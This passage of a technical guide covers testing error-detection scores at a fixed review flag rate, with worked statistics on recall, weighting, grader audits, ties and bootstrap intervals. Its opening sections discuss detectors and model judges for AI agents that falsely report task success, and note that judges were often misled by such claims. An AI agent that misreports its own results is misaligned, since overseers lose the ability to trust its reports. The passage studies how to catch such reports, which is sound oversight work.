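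For the judge, the same calculation gives 44% to 47%. That range fits the smaller sample on which Advani tested the judges, which had about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. At a 10% flag rate, the highest possible recall on such a sample is about 22%, so even a perfect judge would have appeared worse than the detector, with 22% recall against 72%.

One can estimate how the judge would have done on the detector's mix of runs. At a 10% flag rate in the balanced sample, it flagged 13% of the false successes and about 7.5% of the true ones. If only 7% of runs are false successes, the same cutoff flags

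$$0.07\times0.13+0.93\times0.075\approx7.9\%$$

of all runs. The cutoff for the 20% row would flag about 16.5% and catch 25% of the false successes. Interpolating between these points gives the judge a recall of about 16% at a 10% flag rate. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, but it is far below the detector's 72% and not much better than the 10% expected from random review. The detector's lead therefore probably survives the correction, though the published figures overstate it slightly.

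### What the detector's labels contribute

The detector learned from labelled tau2-bench runs, and the judges had no such labels. This advantage shrank as the test runs became less like the training runs. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 when runs were split at random between training and testing, and 0.83 when no task appeared in both sets. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67, close to the best judge's 0.64.

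The published recalls seem to come from the easier end of this range. Joining the detector's three points with straight lines, starting at zero and ending at 100%, gives an average recall of about 88% over all flag rates. By the identity linking average recall to AUROC, this implies an AUROC of about 0.91. That is closer to the AUROC for the random split than to the one for the split by task, so the detector may catch fewer than 72% of false successes on tasks it hasn't seen.

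A simpler linear version of the detector improved from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain. A company that already checks some of its agent's work could collect that many. Without new labels, a detector trained on one service and moved to another has little proven advantage over a judge except speed. The detector takes about one millisecond per run, while the judge takes four seconds.

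Because the labels depend on phrases in the final message, the detector might have learned only those phrases. When Advani removed the final message and trained on the rest of the run, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.932 to 0.924. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, the labels came from a status field in a database, and the detector saw only the agent's sequence of software calls. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new tasks, but it was separating false successes from failures the agent reported as failures, not from true successes.

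On tau2-bench, the judges did much worse than chance at separating false successes from honest failures, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30. They usually gave higher failure scores to agents that admitted failure than to agents that claimed success. If a review queue included every failed run, the honest failures would fill the top of it, even though the agents had already reported them. Sending those runs to a person automatically would leave the review time for runs that claim success. The judge models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

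### Finding errors and correcting them

Error recall counts an error as caught once the answer goes to review, whether or not the review produces a correct answer. Gulati and Wunder tested whether review corrects errors, using additional computation in place of a human reviewer. They ran two models on GSM8K, selected 10% of the problems, had the models solve each of those five more times, and took the most common new answer. The table shows the net number of answers corrected, calculated from the published accuracies.

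| How the 10% was selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 9 | 1 |
| Judge | 22 | 13 |
| Probe | 38 | 13 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers would improve | 120 | 19 |

For Gemma, the probe and the judge produced the same gain, although the probe had found nearly twice as many errors at a 5% flag rate. The two results aren't directly comparable because the flag rates differ and the answers come from separate runs. Still, Gemma had few errors that more attempts could fix, and even an answer that is almost certainly wrong isn't worth retrying if the model will fail again. Solving every problem again would have corrected 19 of Gemma's answers and spoiled seven, compared with 120 corrected and 28 spoiled for Llama.

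Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by the expected benefit of a review:

$$\text{review value}=\frac{r\times c\times h}{q}.$$

Here $r$ is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how easily a reviewer could fix the error, $h$ is how much harm it would do, and $q$ is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of overstating the scope of a scientific finding, and the evidence doesn't show how to reword it. Another has a 60% chance of giving a wrong number, and the reviewer can look up the right one. With the paper's values ($c=0.09$ and $h=2$ for scope, $c=1$ and $h=1$ for numbers) and equal costs, the review values are 0.16 and 0.60, so the reviewer checks the answer with the number first.

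The test used 720 answers based on financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had inserted errors into half of them. An error counted as repairable if a fixed rule could derive the correction from the evidence. The table compares average results over 32 runs for a queue ordered by risk alone and one ordered by review value.

| Flag rate | Answers checked | Errors found, risk | Errors found, value | Repairable errors, risk | Repairable errors, value |
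|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 35 |
| 10% | 72 | 72 | 72 | 14 | 62 |
| 20% | 144 | 142 | 144 | 43 | 102 |
| 40% | 288 | 261 | 281 | 107 | 160 |

Up to a 20% flag rate, the value queue and the risk queue have nearly the same error recall. At 20%, the value queue contains more than twice as many repairable errors as the risk queue, but fewer errors of other kinds. In one run at this flag rate, it left all 60 answers with overstated scope unreviewed. The harm-weighted share of errors left unreviewed was 0.67 with the value queue and 0.55 with the risk queue.

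The risk queue may therefore be better if reviewers can withhold an answer whose error has no obvious correction, because finding the error is then enough to prevent harm. Park and colleagues give no credit for withholding answers.

The benefit also depends on the researchers' hand-set estimates of how easy each type of error is to fix. When they raised both components of $c$ by 0.2, the value queue contained slightly fewer repairable errors than the risk queue. No human reviewers took part, so the actual repair rates are unknown.

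### When a review makes correct answers worse

Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, using models as reviewers. Their main classifier labels a news article as negative, neutral or positive towards a named person or organisation. They flagged the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence and tried several ways to correct them.

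On SentiCoref, a set of Slovenian news articles, the confidence score flagged 216 decisions, of which 90 (42%) were wrong. The overall error rate was 20%, so the score did find errors, but the available reviewers made poor use of it.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second classifier | 24 | 59 | −35 |
| Average of both classifiers | 20 | 42 | −22 |
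| Gemma 3 27B, name hidden | 8 | 17 | −9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, name shown | 11 | 9 | +2 |

The second classifier corrected the most errors but also changed the most correct labels to wrong ones. The best option, Gemma with the name shown, raised macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives the three classes equal weight) by 0.90 points, which could be due to chance. Correcting all 90 errors without introducing new ones would have raised it by 9.14 points. A second classifier can still be useful on other datasets. On NewsMTSC, a set of English political news, averaging a different pair of classifiers raised macro-F1 by 1.51 points, an improvement that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

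These counts show how accurate a queue must be for a given reviewer. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and $b$ the share of correct answers it spoils. If a flagged answer is wrong with probability $r$, the expected gain from reviewing it is

$$r\,a-(1-r)\,b,\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad r>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

On SentiCoref, the second classifier corrected 27% of the wrong decisions but made 47% of the correct ones wrong. If those rates held, reviewing a decision would help only if it had at least a 64% chance of being wrong, but the flagged decisions averaged 42%. For Gemma with the name shown, the rates were 12% and 7%, which lowers the threshold to 37%. When a reviewer introduces errors like this, checking fewer answers can be better than using the whole review budget.

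Recalibration can also change the review queue when answers are ordered by expected corrections, which depend on the actual probabilities of error. This can happen even if recalibration is a strictly increasing map, which keeps the order by risk the same. Suppose an overconfident checking model gives one answer a 90% chance of being wrong and another a 60% chance, and a reviewer could fix half of errors like the first and 70% of errors like the second. The expected corrections are 0.45 and 0.42, so the first answer comes ahead of the second. If recalibration lowers the chances to 50% and 40%, the expected corrections become 0.25 and 0.28, and the second answer moves ahead.

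## Running a fixed-flag-rate test from start to finish

The comparison of detectors for agents that falsely report success used the same flag rates but different samples of runs, which made the error recalls hard to compare. A fair test uses each score to rank the same set of answers, flags the same number of answers each time, and counts the errors among those flagged. In this invented example, a model answered 2,000 questions and got 300 wrong, and a reviewer can check 200 answers. Score A is the confidence score the company already uses, and Score B comes from a probe that might replace it.

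### Sample the answers the reviewer will face

The test needs a random sample of the answers that would enter the reviewer's queue, including refusals, truncated answers and replies with no readable confidence. Sánchez left 14 wrong answers out of the percentages because they had no numeric confidence, but a real queue needs a rule for such answers. The simplest rule is to flag every answer the method can't score, with each one taking up one of the method's 200 places.

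A random sample of an accurate model's answers contains few errors, so testers sometimes oversample answers that look risky. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this with 46,479 machine translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. The labelled sample of 3,000 consisted of the 500 translations that a rough risk score ranked riskiest and 500 from each of five lower-risk bands, which held about 9,000 translations each. Major errors appeared in 6.9% of the sample.

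Estimating the rate for all the translations requires weighting each labelled one by the number it represents. In a band with $N_h$ translations, $n_h$ of them labelled, each labelled translation gets the weight $w=N_h/n_h$. The weights are 1 for the top 500, 17.6 for the next band and 18.6 for the rest. Weighting lowers the estimated rate of major errors to 2.9%.

Weights can change recall even more. The 500 riskiest translations contain 140 of the 207 major errors in the labelled sample, or 68%. In the full set, they contain 140 of an estimated 1,363, or 10%. The weighted formula is

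$$\text{error recall}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}w_i(1-y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(1-y_i)},$$

with $F$ for the flagged answers and $y_i=1$ for a correct answer, as before. The flag rate needs the same weights, so the tester works through the queue until the flagged answers make up 10% of the total weight. Oversampling has a cost here, because one error from a low-risk band counts as nearly 19 and a few such errors can move the result a long way.

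### Grade the answers and audit the grades

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They used a program to compare the replies with lists of accepted answers, then inspected every reply it had marked wrong. Some of those replies were correct, such as "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell".

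| Model | Marked wrong | Actually correct | Dropped as disputed | Errors left | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 86% → 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 88% → 91.9% |

The corrections alone raised accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. The rest of the increase came from dropping a question about the origin of French fries. Together, these changes removed about a third of the apparent errors.

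Grading mistakes especially distort the count of confident-wrong answers, because a correct, high-confidence answer that the grader rejects is counted as a confident mistake. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 answers in the example have a score A of 0.9 or more, and 150 of those are wrong. If the grader rejected 2% of the 1,050 correct ones, 21 false errors would be added to the 150 real ones. About one in eight of the apparent confident-wrong answers would be correct.

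Meyer and colleagues' audit could find correct answers that the program had rejected, but not wrong answers that it had accepted. A tester should therefore also inspect a random sample of the accepted answers. If 2% of 1,700 accepted answers were wrong, there would be 34 hidden errors, and a random sample of 200 would contain four on average.

Auditors shouldn't see the confidence scores, which might influence their judgement. They also shouldn't inspect only the answers that one method flagged, because that would correct one method's results but not the other's.

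Model graders need auditing too. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, and a manual check changed 15 of those labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

A grader may not follow even a clear rule. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six models the results of comparing two responses on five criteria. The instructions said to name no winner if each response was better on at least one criterion. In 1,345 such cases, the models named a winner anyway between 9% and 81% of the time. A grading guide should state how to grade borderline answers, such as a correct figure with the wrong unit, and the audit should check that the grader follows it.

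Using the same model as grader and detector can also make the detector look better than it is. In Metzger's study, the three models that labelled the translations also produced the best risk score. Reviewing the riskiest 10% by this score caught 81.6% of the major errors in the labelled sample, but part of that could be because the same models produced both the labels and the score. As a check, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand. Against those labels, the score was still the best of those tested that needed no human translation.

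### Split by question and fix the choices in advance

Recalibration curves and trained detectors need to be fitted on graded answers that aren't part of the test. If the model answered each question several times, all its answers to a given question should go in either the fitting data or the test data, just as Wang kept all questions about one document together.

Metzger kept all translations of a passage together when choosing the weights for a combined risk score. At a 20% flag rate, the final combination caught an estimated 60.6% of major errors over the full set of translations. On passages held out from the choice of weights, the average catch rate was 54.9%, with large variation between splits. The full-set figure is probably higher partly because the weights were chosen and evaluated on the same data.

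Before seeing any test results, the tester should write down the flag rates, the exact methods to compare and the definition of "confident". Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one method wins somewhere by luck.

Drug researchers have the same problem when they rank chemical compounds for laboratory testing. Their recall is the share of all active compounds that get tested. In *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022) compared three scores at three testing rates, making nine comparisons. At a 10% testing rate, a combined score's recall was 5.9 percentage points higher than that of the best single score. If the two scores were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large would be 2.1%. Adjusting for the nine comparisons raised that figure to 6.2%, above the usual 5% limit.

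The wording of the confidence request also needs to stay fixed. When Meyer and colleagues reworded only that request and kept the models' answers the same, the confidence scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

### Two traps in defining "confident"

Researchers define a confident error in different ways. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a confidence of 0.9 or more, while *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) uses a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The second paper tested a small model built to run on a user's device. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8, so at least 94% of those answers counted as confident.

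A cutoff can fail more badly on recalibrated scores. In the example, 1,200 answers have a score A of 0.9 or more, and 87.5% of them are correct, which leaves 150 wrong. Suppose recalibration moves all their scores to between 0.85 and 0.89. If "confident" still means 0.9 or more, the number of confident-wrong answers drops from 150 to zero, but the reviewer still checks the same 200 answers and finds the same errors.

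If "confident" means the top 60% of answers by the score under test, lowering every answer's score doesn't empty the group. But the reviewer checks only the bottom 10%, which can't overlap with the top 60%. However good the score is, the reviewer therefore catches none of the confident wrong answers until the flag rate passes 40%.

One remedy is to take the 1,200 answers whose original score A was 0.9 or more and use that group for every method, before and after recalibration. In the example, score A catches 105 errors in total and score B catches 129.

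| Original score A | Wrong answers | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 150 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Below 0.9 | 150 | 105 | 89 | 15 |
| All answers | 300 | 105 | 129 | 30 |

Recalibration can't empty this group, but the comparison within it is biased against A. All 200 answers that A flags have scores below 0.9, so even random review finds more errors than A in the top row. The top row still shows what B would add to the current queue if the tester compares B's 40 errors with the 15 from random review. The bottom row shows which score finds more errors overall.

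A separate signal can also define the group, so that neither A nor B decides which answers belong. Wang did this by counting an answer as confident if eight repeated samples all matched it. The test is still biased against any score that resembles the signal. If samples tend to agree when token probabilities are high, a score based on token probability will put most of the group late in the queue.

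The tester could instead rank only the confident answers and flag the lowest 120 of the 1,200 by each score. Score A can now catch some of the errors, because its values there still vary between 0.9 and 1. This measures how well a score sorts confident answers, but not how many confident errors a reviewer would find, since the real queue also contains the other 800 answers. The comparison also still favours B, because the group covers only a narrow part of A's range, where small differences and ties are common, while B's scores may vary as widely as before.

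All three remedies favour some scores over others, so recall over all 300 errors should be the main result. Recall in the confident group can go next to it, with the rule that defines the group and the result expected from random review.

### Flag the same number of answers

To compare the two scores, the tester sorts the 2,000 answers by each score and flags the lowest 200. The cutoff doesn't depend on the grades, so setting it on the test answers gives neither score an unfair advantage.

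A live system has to use a threshold from earlier answers instead, and its flag rate can drift even if the questions stay the same. If the threshold comes from $n_0$ earlier answers and the system applies it to $n$ new ones, the standard deviation of the realised flag rate around a target of $f$ is about

$$\sqrt{f(1-f)\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1n\right)}.$$

With a 10% target, 500 earlier answers and 2,000 new ones, the standard deviation of the realised flag rate is 1.5 percentage points. The rate would then usually be between 7% and 13%, or 140 to 260 flagged answers instead of 200. A change in the questions or the model could move it further from the target.

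Gulati and Wunder dropped an earlier version of their analysis for this reason. They had chosen thresholds that gave the probe and the judge equal precision on the training data, but their precision could differ on the test data, so the recalls weren't comparable. A test of a live system should therefore report both the recall with exactly 200 flagged answers and the actual flag rate with a threshold set on earlier data.

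Some tests use the grades to set the cutoff. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of faulty multi-step reasoning, allows a detector to flag at most 5% of the reliable responses. Methods held to this limit can still give the reviewer different amounts of work. In the example, 5% of the 1,700 correct answers is 85 false alarms, so a method that caught 105 errors would flag 190 answers, and one that caught 129 would flag 214.

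A cutoff chosen using the answers' grades also fits chance features of those answers. To avoid this, the same paper sets the threshold on four fifths of the questions, applies it to the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every question has been in the held-out fifth once. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), which studies models that describe images, chooses a setting on a random half of the images and compares models on the other half. It then swaps the halves, and repeats this for five random splits.

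Tied scores can make it unclear which answers to flag. Suppose 180 answers score below the cutoff, and 100 of them are wrong. Another 50 answers score exactly at the cutoff, 15 of them wrong, but the reviewer can check only 20 of these 50. The reviewer could find anywhere from 100 to 115 errors in total, depending on which 20 are flagged. If the code keeps tied answers in file order, the result depends on how the file was sorted.

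Gulati and Wunder use the expected result of a random choice. Let $W$ be the total number of errors and $W_<$ the number below the cutoff. If $j$ places remain for a tied group of $g$ answers with $W_g$ errors, then

$$\text{expected error recall}=\frac1W\left(W_<+j\,\frac{W_g}{g}\right).$$

Here the expected number of errors found is $100+20\times15/50=106$. The tester must apply the same rule to every method. If a score has large tied groups, the tester should report their size, because a single review could find far more or fewer errors than expected.

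### Compare the recalls in pairs

In the example, 69 errors are in both flagged sets.

| Number of errors | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 69 | 36 | 105 |
| A doesn't flag | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Total | 129 | 171 | 300 |

Score A's error recall is $105/300=35\%$ and score B's is $129/300=43\%$. The reviewer can check only 200 answers, so the highest possible recall is $200/300=66.7\%$.

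B's lead of eight percentage points comes from the 60 errors that only B catches and the 36 that only A catches. An error that both scores catch, or both miss, doesn't favour either score. Separate 95% intervals for each recall are therefore a poor way to judge whether the lead could be luck, because they don't account for both scores having ranked the same answers. These intervals overlap, running from about 30% to 41% for A and from 38% to 49% for B.

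Let $b$ be the number of errors that only B catches and $c$ the number that only A catches. Ash and Hughes-Oliver give a standard error for paired recalls that depends on these counts:

$$SE=\frac{1}{W}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{W}}=\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{96-\frac{24^2}{300}}\approx0.032.$$

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or $8\pm6.3$ points, so B's true lead is probably between about 2 and 14 points.

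Now suppose the test has only 50 errors in 333 answers, and each score flags 33 answers. Both scores catch 12 of the errors, B alone catches another ten, and A alone catches another six. Recall is 44% for B and 36% for A. B still leads by eight points, but the interval now runs from about −8 to 24, so a test this small can't show which score is better.

With few errors, this simple interval can also be too narrow. Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend adding one to $b$, one to $c$ and two to $W$ before calculating it. In the small test, this moves the lower end from −7.5 to −8.2. No adjustment can make up for having almost no errors. Meyer and colleagues, who call their intervals descriptive, had eight or nine errors per model, so catching one more would raise recall by at least 11 points.

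A tester should plan the size of the test by the number of errors it will contain. Let $d$ be the true difference in recall and $p$ the share of errors that exactly one score catches. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of errors needed is about

$$W\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt p+0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

With $d=0.08$ and $p=96/300=0.32$, this gives about 390 errors. Collecting that many would take about 2,600 test answers if the model gets 15% of them wrong, or about 7,800 if it gets 5% wrong and $d$ and $p$ stay the same.

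The paired formula treats each score's cutoff as fixed, but the cutoff depends on every answer in the test. If many answers happen to score low, the cutoff moves down, and the test flags fewer of them than it would with a fixed cutoff. This usually makes recall vary less than the formula implies.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver derive a more exact formula that also uses the error rate near each cutoff and the number of answers, right or wrong, that both scores flag. If 30% of the answers near each cutoff are wrong and the two flagged sets share 100 answers, the interval in the example narrows to about 3 to 13 points. In their simulations, the simple method was less likely than this formula to detect a real difference, but it didn't produce too many false positives.

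### Resample whole questions and flag again

A bootstrap avoids these formulas by repeating the test on many artificial samples. In each round, the tester draws as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. The tester then ranks the drawn answers by each score, flags the lowest 10% and records the difference in recall. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

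The tester has to choose a new flagged set in each round. With the original flags, the number of flagged answers would usually vary between about 174 and 226 instead of staying at 200. The interval would then include variation in the reviewer's workload, which the test is supposed to hold fixed. Some answers appear more than once in a round and have identical scores, so the tie rule applies here too.

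In the bootstrap, drawing whole questions instead of single answers matters when errors come in groups. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers can find errors that the researchers inserted into scientific papers. A reviewer that finds one error in a paper is more likely to find the others, so its bootstrap draws whole papers. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* keeps the three responses to each of its 866 questions together and sets the threshold again in every round.

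Ignoring this grouping can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the 300 errors in the example were 100 distinct mistakes, each repeated three times with the same scores. The standard error would be $\sqrt3$ times as large, and the interval for B's lead would run from about −3 to 19 points instead of 2 to 14.

The bootstrap doesn't show how much the result would change if the tester trained the probe again. Gulati and Wunder measured part of this variation by training each probe from five random starting points. The standard deviation of the AUROC was between 0.003 and 0.014. A tester can do the same for recall at the planned flag rate, and can also vary the training answers.

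### Check that a strictly increasing map changes nothing

A strictly increasing map can't change the order of the answers, so applying one is a quick way to test the code. The tester can put score A through a Platt curve with a positive slope, flag 200 answers again, and check that they are the same 200 as before. Comparing only the number of errors isn't enough, because two different lists can both contain 105 errors.

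If recall changes, the map isn't the cause. The likely explanations are ties, rounding or a bug:

- If the code breaks ties at random, it may choose different answers each time. The expected recall under the tie rule should still be exactly the same.
- Rounding creates new ties. Scores of 0.208 and 0.214 both become 0.21 when the code stores two decimals.
- The code may sort one version from lowest to highest and the other from highest to lowest, or match the new scores to the wrong answers.

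This check works only with strictly increasing maps. Isotonic regression can change the flagged set because it merges scores, and temperature scaling can reorder questions that have three or more options.

The check also can't detect mistakes that affect both versions equally, such as wrong grades or test questions in the training data. Replacing the scores with random numbers catches some other faults. Flagging 200 answers at random should catch 30 of the 300 errors on average, so a result far from 30 suggests a problem in the selection or the counting.

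The published figures should also agree with each other. With error rate $e$, flag rate $f$ and error recall $R$, the error rate among the unflagged answers must be

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{e(1-R)}{1-f}.$$

For score A this is $0.15\times0.65/0.9=10.8\%$, and for score B it is 9.5%. Gulati and Wunder checked the corresponding formula for differences in selective risk on all 42 combinations of model, dataset and flag rate. They also found an outdated file that their other checks had missed by recalculating the judge's probabilities and comparing them with the stored ones.

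### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge the comparison, with the values from the example where there are any.

| Item | Example or details |
|---|---|
| Test population | 2,000 answers; how they were sampled, any exclusions and weights |
| Grading | who or what graded; labels changed among rejected and among accepted answers; questions dropped |
| Fitting data | number of graded answers each method used; how questions were split |
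| Flag rate | 10%, or 200 answers, fixed before the test |
| Error rate and recall ceiling | 15% and 66.7% |
| Error recall | A 35%, B 43%, random review 10% |
| Precision | A 52.5%, B 64.5% |
| Selective risk | A 10.8%, B 9.5% |
| Overlap of errors caught | both 69, only A 36, only B 60, neither 135 |
| Difference in recall | 8 points, 95% interval 2 to 14; whether the bootstrap drew whole questions |
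| Confident-wrong answers | original score A of 0.9 or more: A catches 0 of 150, B 40, random review 15 |
| Ties | size of the tied group at each cutoff; tie rule |
| Threshold from earlier data | realised flag rate and recall on the test answers |
| Invariance check | number of flagged answers that changed, which should be zero |
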